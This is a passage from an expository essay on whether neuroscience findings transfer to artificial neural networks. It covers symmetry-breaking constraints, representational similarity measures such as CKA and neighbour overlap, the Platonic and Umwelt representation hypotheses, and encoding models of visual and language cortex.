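The argument also assumes that the brain and the network perform the same task. Engineers know a network's training objective exactly because they wrote it, but the function of a brain area is usually a hypothesis. Whittington and Dorrell say that, in vision, neuroscientists often don't know the task, let alone the algorithm. People use their eyes to catch balls, read faces and avoid kerbs, and none of these is the same as choosing one of a thousand labels for a photograph. Predicting the next piece of text also doesn't describe the purpose of human language very well.

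Cao and Yamins treat sorting photographs as a stand-in for whatever evolution favoured in primate vision, though they note that the performance of primates and networks still differs on a finer scale. They regard successful prediction of brain activity as evidence that the network's task and constraints resemble those that shaped primate vision, with harder predictions giving stronger evidence. This is reasonable, but if researchers infer a shared task from a match in one brain area, they can use it to predict further matches, not as independent support for the original match.

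### One generic mechanism, two instances

Even if a brain and a network share a task that narrows the possible solutions, a finding about one transfers to the other only if it concerns something their solutions have in common. The philosopher Catherine Stinson's idea of a generic mechanism, which is a real mechanism considered only as a member of some broad type, is one way to describe what that might be. An object belongs to many types, and different types explain different things about it. Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, gives the example of her sewing machine. It would crush her toe because it weighs more than ten kilograms, and it needs a different disc for certain embroidery stitches because it is a particular model from 1956. Similarly, a nerve fibre in its fatty sheath and a stereo cable are both insulated wires, so the general principles of insulated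 wires apply to both.

Lateral inhibition is one of her examples. Cells in the retina inhibit their neighbours, and more active cells do so more strongly. Suppose each cell in a row subtracts a quarter of each neighbour's input from its own. If the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, the middle four cells give 0.5, 0.25, 1.25 and 1. The two cells at the boundary differ by 1, while the cells one step further out differ by only 0.5, so the edge stands out. The arithmetic is the same for artificial units, so anyone who finds this wiring in a network can expect it to sharpen edges without relying on evidence from the retina.

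An inference of this sort goes from one instance to its type, then from the type to another instance. Stinson thinks simple neural network models of the mind are informative about brains because both are networks of densely connected simple units, so what holds for such networks in general should hold for brains. She warns that each step can go wrong. In the first step, we can mistake a peculiarity of the instance for a property of the type. For example, aliens who abducted one human and found blood in the urine might conclude that this was normal for the species. In the second step, some other property of the new instance may interfere. A piano that should fit through a doorway of a certain shape may still stick if the piano is iron and the doorway is strongly magnetic.

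Another difficulty is choosing a type worth reasoning about. The philosophical paper *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) reserves the word "kind" for types whose members reliably share many properties because of some governing principle or mechanism. "Network of simple units" covers a fly's brain, InceptionV1 and GPT-4, so any claim that is true of all of them is likely to be rather weak. "Network with lateral inhibition" covers fewer systems, but we know more about each of them. To transfer a finding, a researcher should look for the type that explains it in the brain, then check whether the network belongs to that type.

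In the companion paper to their argument about constraints, Cao and Yamins suggest that the description should leave out as much as possible while remaining "runnable", meaning that a system built from it would still produce the behaviour. They add that a mapping between a network and a brain should follow the same principles as a mapping between two animals' brains. This seems fair. Neurons in two monkeys don't match one to one, so it would be too strict to require that of units and neurons.

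### Details that constrain and details that serve

Brains have many features that artificial networks lack. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish biological details that constrain which algorithm the brain uses from those that only support whatever algorithm it uses. They make a comparison with a computer. Its silicon must be chemically treated to work, but this doesn't restrict which programs it can run, whereas limited memory does. In the brain, the overlapping kinds of ion channel that keep a neuron working as the temperature changes seem to support whatever algorithm the neuron takes part in. Whittington and Dorrell argue that surprisingly few details constrain the algorithm. They emphasise two, that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity and connections use energy.

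These details matter because they break symmetries. A symmetry here is a change to the neurons' activity that leaves the underlying computation the same. One can scale the activity up and the next connections down, as in the network with weights 2 and 3. One can also rotate the activity, so that each neuron carries a mixture of what two neurons carried before, or permute the neurons by swapping their places. Energy use breaks the scaling symmetry, since large activity and large weights use more energy. Nonnegative firing breaks the rotational symmetry. Long connections take up space and energy, which breaks the permutation symmetry by favouring arrangements in which neurons with similar responses sit close together.

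Whittington and Dorrell illustrate the effect of nonnegative activity with two units and two variables, a case where it is easy to calculate. Let u and v be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The penalty on a code is the average of a₁² + a₂², where a₁ and a₂ are the activities of the two units. In an aligned code, each unit follows one variable. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, one unit follows the sum of the variables and the other their difference, both divided by √2.

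If activity can be negative, each code is cheapest when it is centred on zero. Write x = u − 1/2 and y = v − 1/2. The average of x² is 1/12, and so is the average of y². The aligned code costs

E[x² + y²] = 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6

and the rotated code costs

E[(x + y)²/2 + (x − y)²/2] = E[x² + y²] = 1/6

Energy use gives no reason to prefer either. If activity can't fall below zero, and we raise each unit's activity by the smallest constant that ensures this, the aligned units become u and v, with an energy use of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The rotated units become (u + v)/√2 and (u − v + 1)/√2, with an energy use of 7/12 + 7/12 = 7/6.

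| Code | Negative activity allowed | Activity never negative |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned: one variable per unit | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees: both variables in each unit | 1/6 | 7/6 |

The rotated code's average squared activity, summed over its units, is now 75 percent higher than the aligned code's. A unit's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Rotation leaves the total variance at 1/6, but each unit's mean is 1/√2 in the rotated code and 1/2 in the aligned code, so the squared means add up to 1 instead of 1/2.

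The aligned code does not always use less energy than the rotated code. Here the possible pairs of u and v fill a square, and Whittington and Dorrell say that units specialise in single variables only when the inputs are sufficiently square. If the two variables were never extreme at the same time, the pairs might fill a diamond inside the square. With pairs spread evenly over that diamond, the aligned code would use 7/12 units of energy and the rotated code only 1/3, so the most efficient units would each respond to a mix of both variables.

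Any two settings of the switches produce patterns of activity that are the same distance apart in both codes, and a later layer can recover u and v from either code by adding and subtracting. Findings about the population, such as which inputs it represents as similar, can therefore transfer from a brain to a network even when findings about single neurons don't. If a neuroscientist reports a neuron that follows u alone, it makes sense to ask whether the network's units share the constraints that favour such neurons. The vectors that pass between the layers of a transformer can have negative entries, and training commonly penalises large weights but rarely large activity, so the calculation gives no reason to expect one variable per unit there. The outputs of ReLU units can't be negative, and Whittington and Dorrell cite several studies in which ReLU networks developed more specialised and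 more brain-like units.

### Twisted XOR

In the two-unit example, the constraints decide only how units share out the same information. They can also decide which algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell show this with a task from Devon Jarvis and colleagues called twisted XOR. In ordinary XOR, a network must report whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, are the same or different. The twist is a third input that gives the answer away, though perhaps only faintly:

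| Inputs | Correct output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, Δ) | 1 |
| (1, −1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (−1, 1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (−1, −1, Δ) | 1 |

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can solve this in two ways, both of which always give the correct output. It can ignore the first two inputs and read the third with two hidden units, one for positive values and one for negative. Or it can use four hidden units, each responding to one row of the table.

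Whittington and Dorrell compare the solutions by their cost, the sum of the squared weights. In the solution with two units, let each unit have an incoming weight of size α and an outgoing weight of size β. A hidden activity of αΔ has to produce an output of size 1, so αβΔ = 1. The cost 2(α² + β²) is smallest when α = β = 1/√Δ, which gives 4/Δ. In the solution with four units, each unit's incoming weights point towards its own row, which has length √(2 + Δ²). The same reasoning gives a cost of 8/√(2 + Δ²).

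When Δ is 0.5, the weight penalty is 8 for the two-unit solution and about 5.3 for the four-unit solution. When Δ is 1, the penalties are 4 and about 4.6. The four-unit solution has the lower penalty when Δ is below √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the two-unit solution has the lower penalty above that. A faint clue isn't worth using, because the weights needed to amplify it add too much to the penalty.

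Two systems could thus perform this task without error but use different algorithms, only because the clue was stronger in one system's data. The responses of single units would reveal this difference, which the description "twisted XOR" would hide, and this is why Whittington and Dorrell defend the study of single neurons. Jarvis and colleagues had found the same threshold from a different cause, the speed at which gradient descent learns each solution. Knowing which solution a network reached therefore doesn't tell us whether cost or speed was responsible. This matters for transfer because a brain could share a network's costs without sharing its learning procedure.

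Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". To confirm it in a real brain, neuroscientists would have to know what the brain is computing and then decipher the algorithm. Most of the favourable cases come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where the tasks are better understood than in vision. Whittington and Dorrell are also reluctant to say which details can safely be ignored. They tentatively name ion channels, spikes, dendrites and several others, with exceptions such as neurons that compute with the timing of spikes. The two calculations above are mathematically sound, but how much of the brain they explain is an open question.

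### The extrapolator's circle

Every version of the argument so far requires some knowledge of the target's task, constraints or type. This raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2007), his book on extrapolation in biology and social science. To know that a source is a good guide to a target, we seem to need to know how the target works, but if we knew that, we wouldn't need the source. Khosrowi, in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, finds the circle in economics, where some methods for applying an experiment's result to a new population require so much information about that population that one could work out the effect from the information alone. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, argues that many problems in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

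Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, in which the researcher works out the mechanism in the source, identifies the steps at which the target is most likely to differ, and compares only those. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on inferences from animals to humans, develops the method to justify extrapolation despite relevant differences between the animal and the human, and with limited information about the human. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats at doses that do mice little harm. In both animals the liver turns the poison into a reactive substance that can damage DNA, but mice have an enzyme that disposes of this substance much more effectively. To judge which animal is the better guide to humans, a toxicologist can test how effectively human liver cells perform that one step, without exposing people to the poison.

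With neural networks, the circularity often does no harm, because a researcher who has the weights can check the conclusion directly, for instance by looking for negative connections between neighbouring detectors. Partial checks also take little work. Someone who expects specialised units because the brain has specialised neurons can first check whether the network's activity is nonnegative, and drop the expectation if it isn't.

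Direct inspection has limits, though, because its tools have built-in assumptions. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe a network's activity with few features active at once, so a researcher who uses one will tend to find sparse features whether or not the network computes with them. If the researcher then concludes that the network uses a sparse code, as the visual system is thought to, the tool may have produced part of the match. Changing a feature and observing the output is a better check, because the result doesn't depend on findings about the brain.

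People who draw on brains or evolution to forecast what future AI systems will be like face the circle again, because they can't trace the mechanism of a network that doesn't exist yet. But they can know some of its constraints in advance, such as its architecture, its training objective, its training data and whether its activity can be negative. An argument from constraints is therefore better suited to forecasting than an argument from overall resemblance. It still depends on the claim that those constraints are strong enough to produce the feature, and the best available evidence for that is usually a series of existing networks. If a feature appears reliably as networks grow, it will probably appear in the next one. This is also extrapolation, but between systems that share much more with each other than any of them shares with a brain.

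### Questions for a proposed transfer

Anyone who proposes to carry a finding from brains to networks should be able to answer these questions:

1. What is supposed to match: the task, the algorithm, the population's code or the responses of single units?
2. Did designers build the likeness in, or could the network have copied it from data that people made?
3. Does an untrained network, or one trained for another task, match equally well under the same analysis?
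4. Which constraint explains the finding in the brain, and how do we know that the network is subject to it?
5. Are there other good solutions to the task that lack the feature?
6. At which step are the brain and the network most likely to differ, and has anyone checked it?

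## Measuring shared structure between representations

Researchers must establish that a brain and a network match before they can explain why. To do this, they usually present the same items to both systems, such as a thousand photographs, and compare which items each system represents as similar. For example, if a brain responds similarly to a wolf and a dog but very differently to a teapot, researchers can check whether the network does too. They can rarely compare the two systems unit by unit, because the numbers of neurons and units differ and there is no obvious way to pair them.

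### How strict "the same" can be

A representation of n items is a table with one row per item and one column per unit, so each item is a point in activity space. Two representations are the same up to rotation if turning one set of points, and perhaps reflecting it, would put every point on its counterpart. Rotation changes what individual units respond to but leaves every distance between items unchanged, as with the aligned and rotated codes in the two-unit example. Conversely, if all the distances match, some combination of rotation, reflection and shift will carry one set of points onto the other. The two standards therefore differ only in that matching distances also allows a shift.

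A looser standard allows any invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions more than others. A later layer could read the same quantities from either representation with weighted sums, using different weights for each. But distances can change a great deal. With three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest item to (0, 0) is the one at (1, 0). If we triple every first coordinate, that item moves to (3, 0), and the one at (0, 2) becomes the nearest.

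We can also ignore the sizes of the distances and require only that their order matches, from the closest pair of items to the most distant. A looser test is whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both systems. Systems that pass the first test always pass the second, but two systems can share nearest neighbours and still order the distances differently.

### Three measures and what they ignore

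Real representations never match exactly, so researchers need a score for how similar they are. The definitions here follow *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each system, a researcher calculates how dissimilar the activity is for every pair of items, for instance as one minus the correlation between the two patterns. This gives two lists of dissimilarities, D₁ and D₂, and the score is the correlation between their ranks:

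RSA = corr(rank(D₁), rank(D₂))

RSA takes no account of which units carry the activity. Because this version uses ranks, it also ignores how large the dissimilarities are.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) begins by subtracting each unit's average over the items. If X and Y are the resulting tables, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY measures how closely one unit in the first system and one unit in the second rise and fall together across the items. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating either representation or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it more in some directions than others can change the score. The score depends mostly on the directions in which the items vary most, so a disagreement along any other direction hardly affects it.

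For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, a researcher lists the k nearest neighbours of each item i in the first system, N(i), and in the second, M(i), then averages the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

This score ignores all distances, as well as the arrangement of everything outside the k nearest neighbours.

A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Items A, B, C and D lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one system and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in the other. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, and the six pairwise distances have the same order. But D is 7 times as far from A as B is in the first system, and 100 times as far in the second.

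In the second case, called shuffled clusters, six items lie at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103 in one system and at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101 in the other. Both systems separate the items into the same two groups of three, but every item has a different nearest neighbour in the second system than in the first.

| Measure | Stretched line | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank version) | 1 | 0.73 |
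| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shuffled clusters are the better match by CKA, but they have the lowest possible neighbour overlap. A claim that two systems "have similar representations" therefore means little unless we know which measure it is based on.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows cast by the same world.

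If the hypothesis also held for brains, a finding about how the brain represents the world would be evidence about any sufficiently capable network, whatever its design. Representations common to many models also matter to the study of networks alone. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count them among the signs that such a theory is emerging.

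The main evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models. Researchers take 1,024 Wikipedia images and their accompanying texts, give the images to a vision model and the texts to a language model, and treat each pair as one item. Because nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models had higher scores.

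### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

More capable models also tend to have more layers and more units per layer. Gröger and colleagues show that both can raise the similarity score even when two models have nothing in common.

Suppose two representations consist of independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The covariance between a unit in one and a unit in the other is zero on average, but in any finite sample it will be slightly above or below zero, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up squares, so the positive and negative values can't cancel. With d₁ units in one representation and d₂ in the other, the expected sum is

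d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

The normalization in centered kernel alignment (CKA) leaves a chance level of order d/n, where d is the number of units in each representation and n is the number of items. For Gaussian noise, this level is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. The chance level is this high because random points in a space with very many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so any two such sets have nearly the same geometry.

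Width also inflates the score when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues prove that, if the number of items stays fixed, the measured CKA between two representations can approach 1 as the layers get wider, even when the true CKA is well below 1.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If one system lists k neighbours for an item and the other picks k of the remaining n − 1 items at random, the lists will share k²/(n − 1) items on average. Dividing by k gives

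k / (n − 1)

which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, however wide the layers are. RSA also stayed near zero for unrelated data in their simulations.

Deeper models tend to get higher scores by chance because researchers report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 such pairs, and two with 128 layers each have 16,384. The highest of 16,384 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 4. Gröger and colleagues show that, for M pairs, the expected gap between the highest chance score and the average is at most proportional to √(log M), so the limit is about 2.6 times as high for the deeper models.

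Their remedy, null calibration, is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the items in one model, so that each image is paired with some other image's text, and recompute the score. This preserves the width of the layers and the spread of the points but destroys any real correspondence. After several hundred shuffles, they take as a threshold c the value that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed, and rescale the actual score s:

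calibrated score = max[(s − c)/(1 − c), 0]

Suppose a pair of narrow models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of wide models scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the apparent increase came from width alone. To correct for depth as well, the researcher has to apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest score from that shuffle. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best one would inflate the score again.

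### Which trends survive

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of models, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability. The table also includes unbiased CKA, which has a built-in correction for the effect of finite samples, and Procrustes similarity, which depends on how closely the best rotation fits one set of points to the other.

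| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The raw trend in unbiased CKA presumably came mostly from choosing the best layers, since the measure already corrects for width. Procrustes similarity takes longer to compute, so its figures come from only 48 of the pairs.

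After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The growth of CKA with capability largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remains for the linear version. Neighbour overlap still rises steadily with capability, with a correlation of 0.84, but this doesn't mean that most neighbours are shared. The language models were early ones from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, so these results don't show whether the trend continues in today's models.

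Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends almost entirely on the exact distances between very close items. Its raw scores were near 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero. The models therefore matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods.

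They describe this as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because a match in the whole geometry would imply a match in the neighbourhoods. An exact match does imply this, but a high score does not, since the shuffled clusters have a CKA of 0.999 and no nearest neighbours in common.

### Which items are close, and how close

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways. It looks only at each item's immediate surroundings, and it ignores the sizes of distances. Either difference could explain why its trend survived. To separate them, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, built a measure for each of the four combinations:

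| | Which items are linked | How far apart linked items are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | neighbour overlap | neighbour overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

The left-hand column is called relational structure and the right-hand column metric geometry. The relations in the left-hand column hold between the items that a system represents. In Gentner's theory of analogy, relations hold between the parts of the system itself, so finding that two systems relate the items they represent in the same way doesn't establish that their parts are related in the same way.

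A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items together. To build one, we go through the pairs of items from the closest to the most distant, and link a pair only if no chain of links connects it already. On the stretched line, this gives the links AB, BC and CD in both systems. A tree on n items always has n − 1 links, so the overlap between two trees, T₁ and T₂, is

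tree overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / (n − 1)

which is 3/3 for the stretched line. You and colleagues consider this measure global because the tree has to connect everything. If the items form two distant clusters, lists of nearest neighbours may never mention the other cluster, but the tree must contain a link across the gap.

The weighted versions start from the links that both systems share. You and colleagues first divide all the distances in each system by a large typical distance, to put them on a common scale. A shared link with rescaled lengths a and b then counts not as 1 but as

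w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

The parameter τ sets how strict the comparison is. When τ is 1, the weight is the shorter length divided by the longer one, so lengths that differ by 10 percent give a weight of 0.91. The same difference gives 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. For the stretched line, if we divide the distances in each system by the largest one, the tree overlap falls from 1 to 0.34 when τ is 1 and to about 0.004 when τ is 0.1.

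Using the same items and a similar set of 204 model pairs, with the same kind of calibration, You and colleagues found that both unweighted measures generally rose with model size, and that every pair scored above chance on both. The weighted scores dropped as the comparison became stricter:

| τ | Local score kept | Global score kept | Pairs above chance, local | Pairs above chance, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
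| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

Some of this drop comes from the formula itself, since a smaller τ reduces the weight of any mismatch. Keeping 85.6 percent when τ is 1 is roughly what we would see if the two models differed by about 17 percent on the length of every shared link, which is not a large disagreement.

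The trend with model size is more informative. You and colleagues measured it by rank correlation within each family of models, which wouldn't change if a stricter τ merely shrank all the scores in proportion. For language models, the average correlation between size and local similarity was 0.91 without weighting, 0.74 when τ was 1 and 0.29 at the strictest setting. For global similarity, the figures were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.13. Larger models therefore have more links in common, but there is much less evidence that they agree more on precise distances. You and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced distance with cosine similarity, when they estimated distances along a curved surface, and when they compared video models with language models.

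The evidence for convergence at the global scale is weaker than it first appears, because most links in a spanning tree are short. With two tight clusters of 512 items each, 1,022 of the tree's 1,023 links lie inside a cluster and only one crosses between them. The clusters could be in quite different places in two models, and the models' trees could still be nearly identical. Across the 204 pairs, tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues take this as a sign that local and global convergence go together, but we would also expect it if the two scores measured nearly the same thing. They acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

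These results make findings about which items are close better candidates for transfer than findings about exact distances. If neuroscientists report that a brain area represents wolves as closer to dogs than to cats, there is some reason to expect the same in a network, because capable models increasingly agree on which items are close. If they report that wolves are exactly three times as far from cats as from dogs, there is little reason to expect the same ratio. Even the inference about closeness needs further support, because none of these experiments included a brain.

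### One optimum or many

If larger models do come to share neighbourhoods, the reason may be that they are built and trained under similar constraints. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, and dispute what they call universality, the explanation that all good systems are approaching the one best description of the world. *Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the part of the world that a particular animal can sense and act on and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. Under the hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, actions, goals and resources, and two systems will match to the extent that these constraints overlap. For an artificial network, the counterparts include its architecture, data and training objective.

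This is a more ecological version of the argument from shared constraints, and it also limits transfer to networks whose constraints resemble ours in the relevant respect.

Both views predict matches, so it is more useful to test their predictions about mismatches. Under universality, the common representation is the correct one, and departures from it are errors that differ from system to system. Bosch and colleagues link this to the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. They instead expect many mismatches to be systematic, useful to the system that has them, and predictable from that system's constraints.

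Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor to our three, and migratory birds detect the earth's magnetic field. It would be odd to call either ability a failed attempt at human perception. Many vision models rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and better performance doesn't always make a model more similar to the brain.

The biological examples are weaker evidence against universality than Bosch and colleagues suggest. Huh's hypothesis is about what happens as systems gain capability and data, and a bee has little of either. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't acquire human representations, which is plausible, but nobody can run the experiment. They also cite differences between networks that start from different random weights. These differences are poor evidence for their view, because networks with the same architecture,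 dataset and objective have the same Umwelt, and by their account should differ only by noise.

Their best point is that nearly all the systems researchers have compared learned from data that people made, so the convergence found so far may be imitation of a human point of view. Language and vision models could both represent wolves as similar to dogs because the people who wrote about these animals had seen both.

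Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on much more varied data, objectives and architectures, including data from neglected senses such as smell and echolocation. A researcher could train ten networks, each from different random weights, on echoes recorded by a bat-like robot, and compare them with networks trained on photographs of the same places. If all ten differed from the photograph networks in the same ways, and the differences persisted in larger networks, they would be hard to dismiss as noise. If the differences shrank in larger networks, that would support universality.

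The Umwelt hypothesis needs such predictions more than its rival does. It allows that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid objects that block the way, and attributes them to constraints that all systems share. Unless defenders state in advance which constraints matter, they could explain any match by a shared constraint and any mismatch by a difference in constraints.

### The same geometry, used differently

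All of these scores compare how systems arrange items, and none measures how later processing uses that arrangement. In the shuffled clusters, a later layer might use only the order of the items within each cluster. The two systems would then differ in everything that affects their output, despite a CKA of 0.999. Bosch and colleagues warn that researchers can also miss such differences when they average a score over many items or brain areas, or when they use flexible mappings to fit networks to brain recordings.

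Even a perfect similarity score doesn't show that two networks use the same information. Suppose two networks represent every object with the same two numbers, one for its colour and one for its shape. Their representations are identical, so RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap all equal 1. In one network, the next layer gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0, so it uses only colour. In the other, the weights are reversed, so it uses only shape. If the test images contain only red balls and blue boxes, the two networks will also sort them identically. To detect the difference, someone would have to test them with a blue ball, or change the number for colour inside each network and look at the output.

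## What follows when a network predicts brain activity

Encoding models use a network's activity to predict how strongly each recorded neuron or voxel will respond to new items, which is a more specific test than similarity scores such as CKA. Some networks do well on this test without being trained on brain recordings, and many researchers have concluded that these networks work much as the brain does. If they are right, many findings about the brain should transfer to these networks.

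### How an encoding model works

Suppose a researcher has recorded one neuron while a monkey looked at 1,000 photographs. The researcher runs the same photographs through a network and saves the activations of one layer. Each photograph i now has a recorded response yᵢ and a list of activations xᵢ. Using 800 of the photographs, the researcher looks for weights w that turn the activations into a good estimate of the response. One common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

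Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, the fit could be worthless. A layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 activations, while one widely used brain-imaging experiment has 384 sentences. With many more weights than sentences, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce every recording exactly, including the noise.

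The researcher tests the weights w on the other 200 photographs by applying them to the network's activations and comparing the predictions with the recordings. Only w depends on the brain data, because the researcher does not change the network after training.

Even a perfect model would make errors, because a neuron responds differently each time the same photograph appears. If the photographs account for 40 percent of the variance in a neuron's responses and noise accounts for the rest, no model that predicts from the photographs can explain more than 40 percent, a limit called the noise ceiling. Researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repeated recordings agree, then divide the variance a model explains by it. A model that explains 20 percent of the variance therefore scores 20/40, or 50 percent.

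Some researchers divide correlations instead. The same model then has a correlation of √0.2, or 0.45, against a ceiling of √0.4, or 0.63, and scores 71 percent. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The ceiling is also an estimate, and if it is too low, a score can exceed 100 percent. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a corrected correlation of 0.95 for one visual area with a standard deviation of 0.30, so some values probably exceeded 1.

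### Predicting a monkey's visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) strongly influenced the modern use of this method in vision with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, boats and faces, each on an unrelated background. Electrodes recorded activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and at 128 sites in V4, an intermediate area that supplies much of IT's input.

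The first test covered thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers. Networks that sorted objects into categories more accurately also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better. The correlation between sorting performance and IT prediction was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings, and 0.78 when a search program chose settings for sorting performance. The search used no brain data, yet its best networks predicted IT activity as well as networks chosen for predicting it.

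Yamins and colleagues then developed a larger network using different objects and backgrounds. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7 percent in V4.

The network and the monkeys' brains had more in common than information about the pictures' categories. The correct category labels alone predicted the IT recordings better than chance but much less accurately than the network did, and they explained almost nothing in V4.

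Yamins and colleagues concluded that the demands of recognition, together with a hierarchical architecture, had shaped the visual cortex. Because the architecture was partly borrowed from the brain, the experiment mainly shows what training on recognition adds to a brain-inspired design. Later work on macaques also supports a role for training. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V1, the first visual area of the cortex, matched an earlier network layer than V4 did for most training tasks. In an untrained network with the same architecture, both areas matched the same layer.

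### Predicting the response to sentences

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of human recordings. They called a model's average correlation, divided by the noise ceiling, its brain score. GPT2-XL did best overall:

| Recordings | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL's brain score |
|---|---|---|
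| fMRI, people reading short passages | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain, people reading sentences | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI, people listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% |

The widely noticed figures near 100 percent are percentages of a low ceiling. That ceiling is a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 10 percent of the variance in the recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues contrast it with a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from IT. Because the recordings are so noisy, a model can reach the lower ceiling and still miss most of what the brain does with a sentence.

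Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such relationship with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. But they used existing models that differed simultaneously in size, training data and architecture.

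*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) made more controlled comparisons and found that how well a model predicted words was a poor guide to its brain score. Among four-layer models, an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, predicted activity in most of the language network better than GPT-2 did. A model can therefore get a high brain score without processing sentences the way a transformer does.

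In the 2021 paper, even an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, reached about 51 percent of the ceiling on average. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer architecture might be brain-like before training. To test whether a large number of random activations would be enough, they tried random word representations of the same size, which scored below 15 percent. Size therefore doesn't explain the result, but it remains unclear which property of the sentences the untrained model was passing on.

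### Better models and convergent evolution

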